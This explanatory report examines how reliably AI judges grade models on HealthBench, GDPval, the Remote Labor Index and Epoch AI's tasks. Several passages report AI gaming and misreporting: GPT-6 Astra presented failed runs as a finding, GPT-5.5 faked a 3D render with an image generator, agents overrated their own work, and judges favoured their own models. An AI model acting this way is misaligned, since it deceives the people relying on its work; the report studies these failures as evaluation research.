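| Recommends applying cold | −7 | Yes | −7 |

The answer scores 7 of 24 possible points, or 29%. It would have scored 71% if it had included the warning about blood clots. A single conversation can have a negative score, but a model's average over all conversations can't go below zero.

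The judge is GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. It reads the conversation, the answer and one criterion, then returns a short explanation and "true" or "false". *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) reprints the judge's instructions. If a criterion has several parts, the answer must meet all of them, but it need not include every example listed after "such as". For a criterion with negative points, "true" means that the answer contains the mistake. The instructions state this explicitly because a judge could easily mark a good answer "true" just for being good.

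Grading one model takes 48,562 of these calls, which would cost about $41 at the $0.00084 per call that Hisada and colleagues paid for Gemini 3.8 Flash. They allowed each physician 15 minutes to review one conversation's criteria and mark one answer. At that pace, one physician would need 1,250 hours to cover all 5,000 conversations.

Separate criteria also show where answers fall short. When Agnoli and colleagues used HealthBench to grade the AI summaries at the top of Google's search results, the summaries earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy but only 21.6% of those for completeness.

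### Checking the judge against physicians

OpenAI compared the judge with physicians on 34 "consensus" criteria, which several physicians had approved and which apply to many conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalyzes the data, which contain 60,896 marks from 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Each case pairs one answer with one criterion, and nearly every case has exactly two marks.

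The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases, even though the grading had been split into small questions. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so much of their agreement could have arisen by chance, and kappa works out to only about 0.36.

Because most marks were "met", OpenAI reported macro F1 instead of plain accuracy. F1 measures how well a grader identifies one kind of case:

F1 for "met" = 2 × cases both mark "met" / (grader's "met" marks + physician's "met" marks)

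Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". A judge that marked everything as "met" would match 77% of the physicians' marks. Its F1 would be 0.87 for "met" and 0 for "not met", so its macro F1 would be 0.44.

| Grader | Compared by | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 0.709 |
| GPT-4.1 | Agnoli and colleagues, 3,000 cases | 0.707 |
| Physicians | Agnoli and colleagues, 3,000 cases | 0.681 |
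| Gemma 4 31B | *MeditronFO* | 0.698 |
| Physicians | *MeditronFO* | 0.672 |

*MeditronFO* (2026), a study of medical language models, compared each physician's grades with those of the other physicians who graded the same case. By this measure, GPT-4.1 and the much smaller Gemma each agreed with a physician slightly more often than another physician did.

Physicians disagreed on 30.0% of cases about asking for missing context, 25.8% of those about emergency referrals and 19.2% of those about expressing uncertainty. Across all seven themes, their macro F1 with one another ranged from 0.57 to 0.73. GPT-4.1's overall score of 0.709 is near the top of that range, but this doesn't show how it would rank among individual physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas report that agreement ranged from 55% to 75% both between the judge and physicians and among physicians themselves.

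They attribute GPT-4.1's modest score largely to disagreement among the physicians, since no judge can match both physicians when they differ, but this explains only part of it. If every case had two marks, a judge that matched all the unanimous pairs would score between 0.80 and 0.86, depending on how it marked the split pairs. GPT-4.1 must therefore also have contradicted physicians in many cases where they agreed.

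Which physician was marking explained only 2.4% of the variation in marks, so the disagreement did not come mainly from a few strict physicians. Which criterion they were applying explained 15.8%, and most of the rest depended on the particular case or on chance. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked information or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.4% where the medicine itself was unsettled and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. Clearer conversations might therefore reduce disagreement, although this factor explains only about 3% of the variation in it. No physician marked the same case twice, so it is unknown how often they would have contradicted themselves.

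### Criteria written for one conversation

OpenAI's comparison covers only the consensus criteria, but in Agnoli and colleagues' sample, 85% of the criteria each applied to only one conversation. Hisada and colleagues tested judges on such conversation-specific criteria, after adapting 79 conversations to Japanese medicine. Two physicians marked the same answer to each conversation and agreed on 75.6% of the criteria, with a kappa of 0.51. The resulting scores differed by an average of 23.5 percentage points per conversation. Such differences shrink when averaged over thousands of conversations, but the score for a single answer is unreliable.

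The nine judge set-ups tested had F1 scores of 0.80 to 0.85, while the two physicians' F1 with each other was 0.756. These scores don't show that the judges were better, because the judges' marks were compared with a final version that the research group had settled after reviewing disagreements. Against that same version, the physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898, though they had an advantage because their own marks had helped to determine it. The best judge was probably about as good as a physician.

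### Disagreement hidden in the criteria

All these comparisons test whether a judge applies a criterion as a physician would, not whether the criterion is right. In HealthBench, most of the human judgment goes into deciding what a good answer contains and how many points each part deserves, and agreement statistics don't measure disagreement at that stage.

Hisada and colleagues found contradictory criteria for a conversation with a breastfeeding mother who takes the antidepressant sertraline and feels groggy. One criterion gives 7 points for suggesting that she might split or skip a dose, and another deducts 10 for recommending such a change without first telling her to consult her psychiatrist. The same advice can meet both, for a net loss of 3 points, even when the judge marks every criterion correctly. Another pair rewards suggesting caffeine for drowsiness and penalizes recommending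 more caffeine while breastfeeding. Hisada and colleagues attribute the contradictions to merging criteria from several physicians. Those physicians would have disagreed openly if they had graded the answer directly, but here their disagreement appears only as a lower score.

Other criteria contained plain mistakes. One deducted 8 points for sensible instructions for when an ambulance arrives, and another broke off mid-sentence. Two more criteria for the leg-cramp conversation deducted 9 and 10 points for leaving out the same medical advice the first two rewarded. With those included, the invented answer above falls from 29% to −12.5%, because it loses 10 points for the missing warning as well as failing to earn 10.

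Reviewers flagged 67 items in the Japanese version of HealthBench, about 2% of the criteria, though specialists may have corrected others before the review. Roughly a third of the problems came from the original HealthBench. Errors at this rate are unlikely to change a ranking of very different models, but they can badly distort the score for one conversation.

Some criteria are also right in one country but wrong in another. In a conversation about chest pain, Claude Opus 5.5 told a Japanese user to call 119, the correct ambulance number. It scored 51% under a direct translation of the criteria, which called for Brazilian emergency numbers, and 84% under the adapted criteria. Across 18 models, the two versions still produced similar rankings.

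*GAPS* (2025), which proposes a rival test, objects more generally that physicians chose the points by hand, without stating why one element ranks above another or formally linking their choices to medical evidence. It derives its criteria automatically from clinical guidelines. That would make the criteria easier to trace to their source, but someone must still decide which guideline applies and how much each omission matters.

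### Errors that no criterion covers

A rubric can only penalize mistakes that its authors anticipated. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this by planting one medical error, such as a wrong dose or a missed drug interaction, in an otherwise unchanged answer. They used 500 HealthBench conversations and 13 types of error, and graded both versions of each answer with the original criteria.

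The most common result was a tie between the two versions. Farrow and colleagues measured how often the original scored higher, counting each tie as half, so that random scoring would give 0.5. HealthBench reached only 0.599. The original scored higher in a majority of comparisons for just three of the 13 error types. Wrong doses and numerical thresholds were among the hardest errors to detect, even though clinicians strongly agreed that they could change a patient's treatment.

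Some of the planted errors were not serious. Twelve clinical reviewers checked 117 pairs and concluded in about 80% of their reviews that the error could change diagnosis or treatment. The original answers may have contained mistakes too. But neither limitation can explain why so many scores stayed exactly the same.

A stronger judge would not solve the problem. When Farrow and colleagues regraded 2,039 pairs with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2, ties were still the most common outcome. If no criterion covers the dose, a dosing error can't affect the score, even if the judge detects it. HealthBench has some catch-all criteria, such as "The response has no factually incorrect information", which appears in eight of the 79 conversations that Hisada and colleagues adapted. But that criterion requires the broad judgment that the rubric was meant to replace, because the judge has to find the error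 without being told what to check.

Farrow and colleagues also tried looking up each claim online. On pairs whose scores had tied, the search tool picked out the planted error as a claim to check in 88.7% of cases and found it unsupported in 87.5% of those. It also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers, but without a physician's review, it is unclear how many of those flags were false alarms.

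### HealthBench Professional

In April 2026, OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 conversations with clinicians about patient care, medical writing and research. Becker's Physician Leadership reported in *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* that about a third came from physicians deliberately looking for the models' weaknesses. OpenAI also included the hardest conversations at 3.5 times their natural rate.

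| Source of the answers | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians, with internet access and no time limit | 43.7 |

OpenAI built the test, ran it on its own models, and used GPT-5.4 as the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a judge may overlook mistakes that models from its own family tend to make. This could have inflated the two GPT-5.4 scores, but it doesn't easily explain why Claude and Gemini also matched or beat the physicians. It is safer to conclude only that the models met more of the listed criteria. HealthBench Professional averages only 2.16 criteria per conversation, compared with 11.45 for the original HealthBench in Farrow and colleagues' sample, and it did little better than chance at detecting the errors they planted.

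Long answers have an advantage on both tests because they have more chances to meet a criterion, so OpenAI also reports a length-adjusted score. For every 500 characters beyond 2,000, an answer loses 2.99 percentage points on HealthBench and 1.47 on HealthBench Professional, and shorter answers gain at the same rates. Whether a model appears to have improved can depend on the rate. In *MeditronFO*, medical training raised one model's HealthBench score by 10.0 points but made its answers 1,810 characters longer. The gain falls to 4.6 points at the lower rate and disappears at the higher one.

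### Keeping the judge or replacing it

GPT-4.1 is still the standard HealthBench judge, although most newer models are more capable. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* says the company's current public runs use GPT-4.1 to grade HealthBench and GPT-5.4 at low reasoning effort to grade HealthBench Professional, with fixed copies of the conversations and criteria. Using the same judge keeps new models' scores comparable with those of older models.

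*MeditronFO* shows how much scores can change with the judge. It compares OpenAI's published scores for gpt-oss-120b with the scores two other judges gave to a new set of answers from the same model.

| Judge | All criteria | Consensus criteria only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI's run) | 53.0 | 90.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 59.9 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 69.3 | 90.1 |

Gemma's and Qwen's scores for the same answers differed by more than 9 points. Compared with GPT-4.1, Gemma was more lenient overall but stricter on the consensus criteria, so subtracting a constant can't convert one judge's scores into another's. But in *Health-SCORE* (2026), GPT-4.1's and OpenAI o3's scores for the same GPT-5 answers were within one point of each other in all five categories.

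A newer judge is not necessarily better at this task. In the Japanese comparison, Qwen3.8 27B had the highest F1 of the nine set-ups, at 0.851, and the much larger GPT-6.1 Sol had the lowest, at 0.795. Qwen did better with its step-by-step reasoning turned off, and laboratories can download it and freeze their own copy. Replacing the judge can also fail for practical reasons. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) reports that OpenAI's content filter rejected every HealthBench grading call to GPT-5.5.

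The main danger of a frozen judge is that developers may train models to score well with that particular judge. *Judging the Judges: Confidence and Disagreement in Rubrics as Rewards* (2026) trained models on the verdicts of different judges, then had both GPT-4o-mini and GLM-5.3-Flash grade their HealthBench answers. A model trained on GPT-4o's verdicts scored 33.5 with GPT-4o-mini and 28.5 with GLM, while one trained on DeepSeek's verdicts scored 33.8 with GPT-4o-mini and 33.2 with GLM. With GPT-4o-mini as the only judge, the two models would have looked almost equally good. Regrading a sample of saved answers with another company's judge can reveal such a gap, and continuing to use the frozen judge for the main series keeps those scores comparable.

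## Experts grading professional work: GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

A physician can check a chatbot's answer to a health question in minutes. Models now also produce spreadsheets, legal memos, slide decks and 3D designs, which can take a professional a day to make and more than an hour to check. A reliable model judge would save far more money on this work than on chatbot answers, but the grading would be harder to automate because the judge must open files and operate software as well as read text.

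### A day's work, graded blind

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that OpenAI built from the real work of professionals in 44 occupations, including software developers, lawyers and nurses. The professionals who wrote the tasks averaged 14 years' experience. Each task contains a request, often with reference files, and the finished work a professional delivered. In one task, a touring band's sound technician has to make a one-page plan of the stage showing every microphone, amplifier and monitor.

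The full set has 1,320 tasks. OpenAI released 220 of them, five per occupation, and used these for its main results. The professionals estimated that the 220 tasks take an average of 404 minutes each, or nearly seven hours.

The graders worked in the same occupation as the task's author. They read the request and the reference files, then ranked two or more unlabeled deliverables and explained their choices. A model's score depends on how often its work beats or ties the professional's. The work of the best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, beat or tied the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons.

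The grading was not perfectly blind. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but did not change the writing style. OpenAI's models used many dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Graders with strong opinions about AI could have recognized the machine's work and graded it higher or lower as a result.

The ranking also depended on what graders cared about. Claude did best on appearance, such as slide layout, while GPT-5 did best on accuracy, such as following instructions and calculating correctly. Graders can see bad formatting at a glance but need time to find a wrong formula in a spreadsheet, so hurried graders would probably have favored Claude even more.

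### What 1,980 comparisons cost

Each model attempted every task three times, and three professionals compared each attempt with the human deliverable. That makes nine comparisons per task, or 220 × 9 = 1,980 per model. Professionals took an average of 109 minutes the first time they graded a task, which is worth $86 at the median wages for their occupations. At that rate, grading one model costs

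1,980 × $86 ≈ $170,000

and takes about 3,600 hours, more than a year and a half of full-time work. A vote in MT-Bench cost 50 cents.

The true figure could be lower. Graders were probably faster when they returned to a task whose files they had already read, and those who ranked several models' work in one sitting would have spread the reading time over more comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues say only that the average comparison took over an hour. At exactly one hour each, the cost would be about $94,000. For all seven models in the main comparison, this estimate and the earlier one give a total of about $660,000 to $1.2 million. On the other hand, experienced professionals usually earn more than the median wage, which would raise the cost.

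That money bought less precision than 1,980 comparisons might suggest, because the nine comparisons for each task share a request and a human deliverable. For a win rate near 50%, the margin of error would be about 2 percentage points if all the comparisons were independent, and nearly 7 if the nine for each task always had the same result. The true margin is somewhere in between.

Grading more deliverables once each would again have given a steadier average for almost the same price, since each GPT-5 deliverable cost about 76 cents to generate. But then the researchers could not have measured how well the graders agreed.

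The time needed for checking also limits how much a model saves at work. GPT-5 was about 90 times as fast as a professional, taking some 4.5 minutes per task. Suppose an employee checks its work and starts over whenever it is worse than what a professional would have produced, which Patwardhan and colleagues put at 61% of the time. The average task then takes

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

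compared with 404 minutes without AI, a saving of only 11%. With the weaker GPT-4o, the same routine takes longer than doing the work without AI. These estimates leave out the cost of a serious mistake that the employee misses.

### Why the five-point gap is larger than it looks

OpenAI also built a model judge from GPT-5 to make the same comparisons. To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues score each grade as 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0 if the grader prefers the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. For two graders with scores H1 and H2,

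agreement = E[1 − |H1 − H2|]

where E means the average over all pairs of grades. Two graders who give the same grade get full credit, and a tie against a win gets half. By this measure, people agreed with one another 70.8% of the time, and the judge agreed with people 65.7% of the time.

The half credit raises both figures. If two graders ignored the work and chose each score a third of the time, the nine combinations in this table would be equally likely.

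| | Second grader: 0 | Second grader: 0.5 | Second grader: 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First grader: 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| First grader: 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| First grader: 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The entries add up to 5, so random graders would average 5/9, or 55.6%. The share of the possible agreement beyond chance is therefore

people: (70.8 − 55.6) / (100 − 55.6) ≈ 34%

judge: (65.7 − 55.6) / (100 − 55.6) ≈ 23%

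The judge's agreement beyond chance is only about two-thirds of people's. The exact share depends on how often graders declare ties. If they never declared ties and preferred each side half the time, chance agreement would be 50%. Corrected for chance, agreement would then be 42% for people and 31% for the judge, which is still a quarter lower.

The simple error model from earlier, which ignores ties, gives a similar result. Under that model, a professional picks the wrong deliverable about 18% of the time, and the judge does so about 26% of the time.

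Patwardhan and colleagues say they did not use kappa or alpha because their scores are ordered rather than separate categories. That is a weak reason, since Krippendorff's alpha can handle ordered scores. A chance-corrected figure would also have helped interpret their finding that agreement was highest for the weakest models. They point out that weak work is easier to tell from a professional's, but lopsided results also raise agreement by chance. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons, and two graders who picked it at random that often, with no ties, would agree 78% of the time.

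### What professionals disagreed about

The graders agreed with each other only 70.8% of the time. Some of the disagreement was probably a matter of taste, since Patwardhan and colleagues say that graders often considered style, structure and relevance as well as correctness. Vague tasks don't seem to be the main cause, because the graders rated 89% of tasks as well specified.

In a follow-up, the researchers asked other professionals how bad GPT-5's work was on tasks where it had lost to a human's. In about 23% of the ratings, the new professional disagreed with the original grader and preferred GPT-5's work. In about 29%, they judged it bad or worse, including roughly 3% in which they judged it catastrophic for errors such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. In the remaining half or so, they judged it acceptable but weaker than the human's.

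A win rate is therefore a poor measure of how much of a model's work is usable. Two models could each lose 60% of their comparisons, one because its work is slightly less polished and the other because it makes dangerous mistakes. To tell them apart, graders have to score the work against a fixed standard as well as compare it with a rival's.

### Where OpenAI's judge fell short

The judge agreed less with people when it graded the stronger OpenAI models, which Patwardhan and colleagues link to self-preference. The difficulty of grading strong work could also contribute, but it is unlikely to explain the drop alone, because the judge's agreement with people was closer to the level between two people for other companies' models, including Claude Opus 4.1, the strongest in the test. This weakness matters most to OpenAI, which would likely use such a judge to compare its own new models.

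The researchers also excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the judge had no internet access, could run only one programming language, had trouble with sounds other than speech, or lacked fonts needed to display a document correctly. The 65.7% figure leaves out these tasks and any comparison in which the judge failed to return a valid grade. A company that used the judge would still need people to grade the work it couldn't.

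OpenAI made the judge public but continued to recommend grading by professionals.

### The same tasks with no human graders

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, now runs the 220 public tasks without people. In its version, GDPval-AA, two models attempt the same task, and a third model decides which submission is better. The judge for each comparison is one of three models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash or Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The judge receives the request, the reference files and both submissions in random order, without the models' names. It receives documents as both text and page images.

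A statistical model turns the results into Elo ratings, the kind used in chess, and allows for judges sometimes choosing the weaker submission. Artificial Analysis estimates how often this happens from the judges' past verdicts. The estimate can show that a judge's choices don't fit the overall ranking, but not that the ranking is wrong, because every verdict behind it came from an AI model.

Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* lists Claude Opus 5.5 first with a rating of 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full (1857) and Kimi K3.1 Pro (1856). Each rating has a margin of error of 25 to 27 points, so the three are effectively tied.

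The biggest loss in GDPval-AA is the comparison with human professionals. OpenAI compared every model's work with a professional's, so a score of 47.6% means that the model's work was nearly as good by that test. GDPval-AA compares models only with one another and sets the scale by giving DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a rating of 1600. Claude Opus 5.5's rating of 1866 means that it usually beats that model, but the ratings don't show whether any model is better or worse than a professional. Artificial Analysis' published method also doesn't describe any check of these judges against human grades, so the only evidence that models can grade these tasks is OpenAI's test of a different judge in 2025.

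Only one of the three judges grades each comparison, so the other two can't overrule a bad verdict, but each judge's bias affects only a third of the results. If each judge raised the win rate of its own company's models by 9 points in the comparisons it graded, their overall win rate would rise by 3 points, or about 20 points on the usual Elo scale. That is twice the gap between first and third place, and it would help only the three companies with a judge on the panel. Meta and Kimi have no judge, and their models still came second and third, so any such bias is not large enough to keep other companies out of the top three, though it could still decide which model is first.

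For tasks with audio or video, Artificial Analysis always uses Gemini 3.8 Flash, which can process such files directly. Any preference it has for Google's models would fully affect the results on those tasks.

Artificial Analysis has tried stronger designs elsewhere. In its version of a legal test made by the software company Harvey, three judges, which are different models, grade every criterion, and the score is the share of judges who pass it. This takes three times as many calls as using one judge, but it shows where the judges disagree. Artificial Analysis also checked the panel for self-preference and found little. In AA-Briefcase, a test of longer office projects, each criterion is graded by a single judge, which is the same for every model tested, so a strict judge affects all models equally.

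GDPval-AA was part of Artificial Analysis' main index until version 5.0 and is now a separate test.

### A judge that accepted too much

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI agents can do freelance work well enough for a client to accept it. It uses 240 real projects in areas such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human graders compare an agent's files with those of the professional who did the job. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. The Center for AI Safety, a research organization, developed the index with Scale AI.

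The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported an attempt to replace the human graders with a judge, an agent built on a leading model. The judge inspected both sets of files in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers calibrated it on earlier work by four other agents, for which people had accepted 3.3% of projects. They adjusted a single threshold until the judge accepted about the same share, then had it grade two newer models.

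| Work graded | Accepted by people | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier agents, used for calibration | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge accepted 43 of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 15. Even if the 43 included all 15 of those, people had rejected the other 28, so at least 65% of the judge's acceptances were wrong. For Opus 4.8, the figure is at least 56%. People can also misjudge a project, but random human error is unlikely to produce a gap this large in the same direction for both models. With other reasonable thresholds, the judge still accepted two and a half to three times as many projects as people did.

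### Why the calibration did not carry over

Calibration matched only the total share of projects accepted. A judge can match that share while accepting many bad projects, as long as it rejects about as many good ones. Even if the judge had accepted mostly the right projects from the earlier agents, the threshold would work for a new model only if the judge's errors stayed the same. They probably changed, because the new models failed in different ways.

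Many early failures were easy to see. In the index's first round, the best agent completed 2.5% of projects. Scale AI found that 35.7% of failed submissions from that round were incomplete or malformed, with truncated videos, missing source files or empty folders. Better models make fewer of these mistakes, so a larger share of their failures look finished.

In this invented example, a judge can tell only whether work looks finished. Of an old model's 240 projects, ten look finished, and eight of those are good enough. The judge accepts 4.2% when the correct share is 3.3%, which seems close. Of a new model's 240 projects, 45 look finished, and 20 of those are good enough, so the judge accepts 18.8% when the correct share is 8.3%. The judge applies the same standard to both models, but looking finished is a much weaker sign of quality in the new model's work.

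The Center for AI Safety uses a bathroom renovation to illustrate the problem. The client supplied a scanned floor plan, photographs and measurements, and wanted a clean floor plan, furniture layouts and realistic images of the new room. An architect produces realistic images by building a 3D model of the room and having software calculate how it would look. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but made it with an image generator. Its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface materials, so the picture didn't show the design the client would receive.

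A person who opens the 3D file sees this quickly. A model judge has to start the right program, load the project and rotate the view, and operating such software is among the tasks that current agents do worst. The Center for AI Safety concludes that the judge has the same weaknesses as the agents it grades. The judge is therefore least able to find the faults that those agents are least able to avoid. In the earlier chatbot tests, by contrast, model judges sometimes shared a bias with people.

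A second AI agent used with the newer models may have made this worse. The Center for AI Safety had this agent review each deliverable as a demanding client would and send it back until the agent approved it or the money ran out. This improved the work, but the finished files had already been checked by an AI much like the judge, so the remaining faults would tend to be ones that such reviewers miss. The Center for AI Safety does not give this as a cause, and testing it would require the judge to grade work the same models produced without the reviewer.

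### Ranking models and measuring their level

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as the human graders did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90 (1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation). The Center for AI Safety therefore considers the judge useful for tracking relative progress, but not for measuring how much work AI can do.

That conclusion is reasonable, but there is little evidence for the ranking. The correlation covers only a few models, and with five, swapping one neighboring pair would lower it from 1 to 0.90. The judge did place both newer models well above the older ones, but that distinction is easier to make. Between the two newer models, it put Opus 4.8 ahead by only two projects, 45 to 43, while people put it ahead by five. The judge overestimated GPT-5.5 more than Opus 4.8, and a slightly larger gap between these errors would have reversed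 their order.

A ranking stays accurate only if the judge is about equally lenient with every model. If one company's models learned to fake pictures and another's did not, the judge would move the first company up the ranking for producing worse work.

Mixing human and model grades is riskier still. People accepted 15.8% of the projects by a third new model, Claude Fable 5, nearly twice the share they accepted from Opus 4.8. Someone who compared that result with the judge's 18.8% for Opus 4.8 would wrongly conclude that Opus was better.

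A ranking is enough for a company that has already decided to use an AI agent and is choosing between two, even if the judge overrates both. To decide whether it can stop checking the agent's work, the company needs to know what share of that work is acceptable. Based on the judge's figures, it would expect about one GPT-5.5 project in six to be acceptable, but people found only one in 16 acceptable. To correct the judge's threshold, people would have to grade some of the new model's work, which is the expense the judge was meant to avoid.

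### Epoch AI's own jobs as a test

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own work and had the results graded by hand. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in the October round, covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data center research and research design. Each model received about as much background as a new employee would, plus its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

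In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), graders used a rubric of the standards that Epoch AI applies to its employees. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand over the task. The rubric therefore measures models against a fixed standard, which comparing them only with each other does not.

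Despite the 65% figure, Hong and colleagues say that Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every one of these deliverables if an employee had submitted it. The models may also have met mainly the easier criteria. For example, they could suggest promising research questions but had trouble designing experiments to answer them.

One mistake shows why this work is hard to grade. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what those models could do. The write-up contained the expected result and interpretation, but both were worthless, and a grader could only tell by understanding the experiment well enough to ask why so many runs were empty.

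Hong and colleagues say that this kind of evaluation takes more work than most standard benchmarks. Testing six models on eleven tasks produces 66 deliverables. If each took as long to check as one in GDPval, grading them all would take one person 120 hours, or three weeks. But eleven tasks is still a small sample. If a model's scores had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, the margin of error on its average would be about 15 points.

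The absolute score also depends on which tasks are in the test. Epoch AI dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that job. Removing tasks that models can already do keeps the test difficult, but the average score then understates how much of Epoch AI's work models can handle.

A second round followed in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models tested met the employee standard, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. A high benchmark ranking therefore did not mean that a model's work was good enough to accept.

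The Center for AI Safety noticed that agents in the Remote Labor Index tended to overrate their own work. One of Epoch AI's design tasks suggests how this could happen. Fable 5.1 put far more information into a chart than a reader could take in, while the human designer made a clean, simple one. A model that treats the extra detail as an improvement would probably also prefer the crowded chart if it had to judge the two.

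Such mistakes would make it difficult to restore the comparison with human professionals to a test like GDPval-AA. Artificial Analysis could rate the professionals' deliverables alongside the models'. But the Remote Labor Index's judge greatly overrated AI work when comparing it with a professional's. If the judges on the panel did the same, the professionals' rating would be too low, and the models would appear to overtake them before they actually had.

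## Tests of whether a model judge can replace a human grader

Studies often report that a model judge agrees with people at least as well as people agree with each other, but in many of these studies the two figures are not comparable. Researchers compare the judge with a pooled label, such as the median or majority of several human grades, but compare each person with other individuals. Pooling cancels out much of the random error, so the judge is compared with a less noisy label than the people are.

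### How pooling makes a judge look better

Suppose several people and a model judge mark answers as pass or fail. Each person is right 80% of the time, the judge is too, and they all make their mistakes independently. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%

The majority of three people is right 89.6% of the time, so the judge agrees with the majority more often:

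0.8 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.104 ≈ 74%

The judge looks six points better than people although it is only as accurate as they are. It would agree with the majority of nine people 79% of the time. Even a judge that was right only 73% of the time would agree with the majority of three people 68% of the time, and so appear as accurate as a person.

For a fair comparison, people need the same kind of target. With four graders, a researcher can leave out each one in turn and compare their grades with the majority of the other three. In this example the result is 74%, the same as the judge's. This figure is the **held-out-human baseline**. (The 2023 claim that GPT-4 had reached human-level agreement largely avoided the problem, because it rested on comparisons with individual voters.)

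A judge's agreement figure is hard to interpret without a human baseline. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had nine people and two small models score 300 answers from an early language model. The better judge, Qwen 2.5 7B, had a correlation of 0.34 with the average human score. The people's scores had an average correlation of 0.97 with one another, so 0.34 is a poor result here, though it might be respectable on a matter of taste. Random variation doesn't explain the gap, because the judge gave identical scores in all three runs for 92% of the answers.

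Pooling can also lead researchers to choose the wrong judge. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) examined items on which more than one grade is defensible and found that choosing a judge by its agreement with pooled labels could yield one that performed up to 34% worse than the judge another method would have selected.

### Clear items and disputed items

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Beyond correlation* that an overall figure can also hide where a judge fails. They grouped items by how much people agreed on them, then measured the judge separately in each group. In one of their datasets, MNLI, five people had labeled each pair of sentences by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha, with Claude 3 Sonnet as the judge.

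| Items | Share of items | Between people | Judge and human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The judge seems to match human graders overall because it does better than they do on disputed items, but it sometimes contradicts a unanimous panel on the clearest items. Elangovan and colleagues point out that, in a field such as medicine, that kind of mistake could reveal a serious fault.

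The judge's lead over people on disputed items is little evidence that it grades well. When two people disagree about whether an answer passes, their agreement on that item is zero, but a coin flip always matches one of them and so scores 50% agreement with people. Elangovan and colleagues confirmed with simulated labels that a random grader can look better than people when enough items are disputed.

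The perfect human score on clear items is also artificial, because the researchers defined clear items as those with unanimous grades. Grouping items by human agreement shows where a judge and people differ, but it exaggerates the difference for the items with the most and the least agreement.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the held-out comparison into a test that a judge passes or fails. At least three people and the judge grade the same sample of items. The researcher then takes these steps:

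1. Leave out one person. For each item, measure how well that person's grade matches the grades of the remaining people, and do the same for the judge. With categories, the measure is the share of the remaining people who chose the same label. With numerical scores, it is the typical distance from theirs.
2. Calculate J, the share of items on which the judge matches the others at least as well as the person does, and P, the share on which the person matches them at least as well as the judge does. Ties count toward both.
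3. Test whether J is significantly greater than P − ε. The allowance ε (epsilon) reflects how much cheaper the judge is. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 for skilled graders such as students, and 0.1 for crowd workers.
4. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose the judge is closer to the others on 15 of 100 items, the person is closer on 20, and they tie on 65. J is then 0.80 and P is 0.85, so the judge is 0.05 behind, with a standard error of about 0.06. If ε is 0.2, the judge is within the allowance by 2.5 standard errors and wins. If ε is 0.1, the margin is less than one standard error and the judge does not win.

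A judge can therefore pass while being somewhat worse than the people it would replace. The suggested allowance is largest for experts because they cost the most, but mistakes in expert work often do the most harm. Calderon and colleagues accept other values if researchers can justify them, and they list the consequences of mistakes as one reason to consider.

### Results on ten datasets

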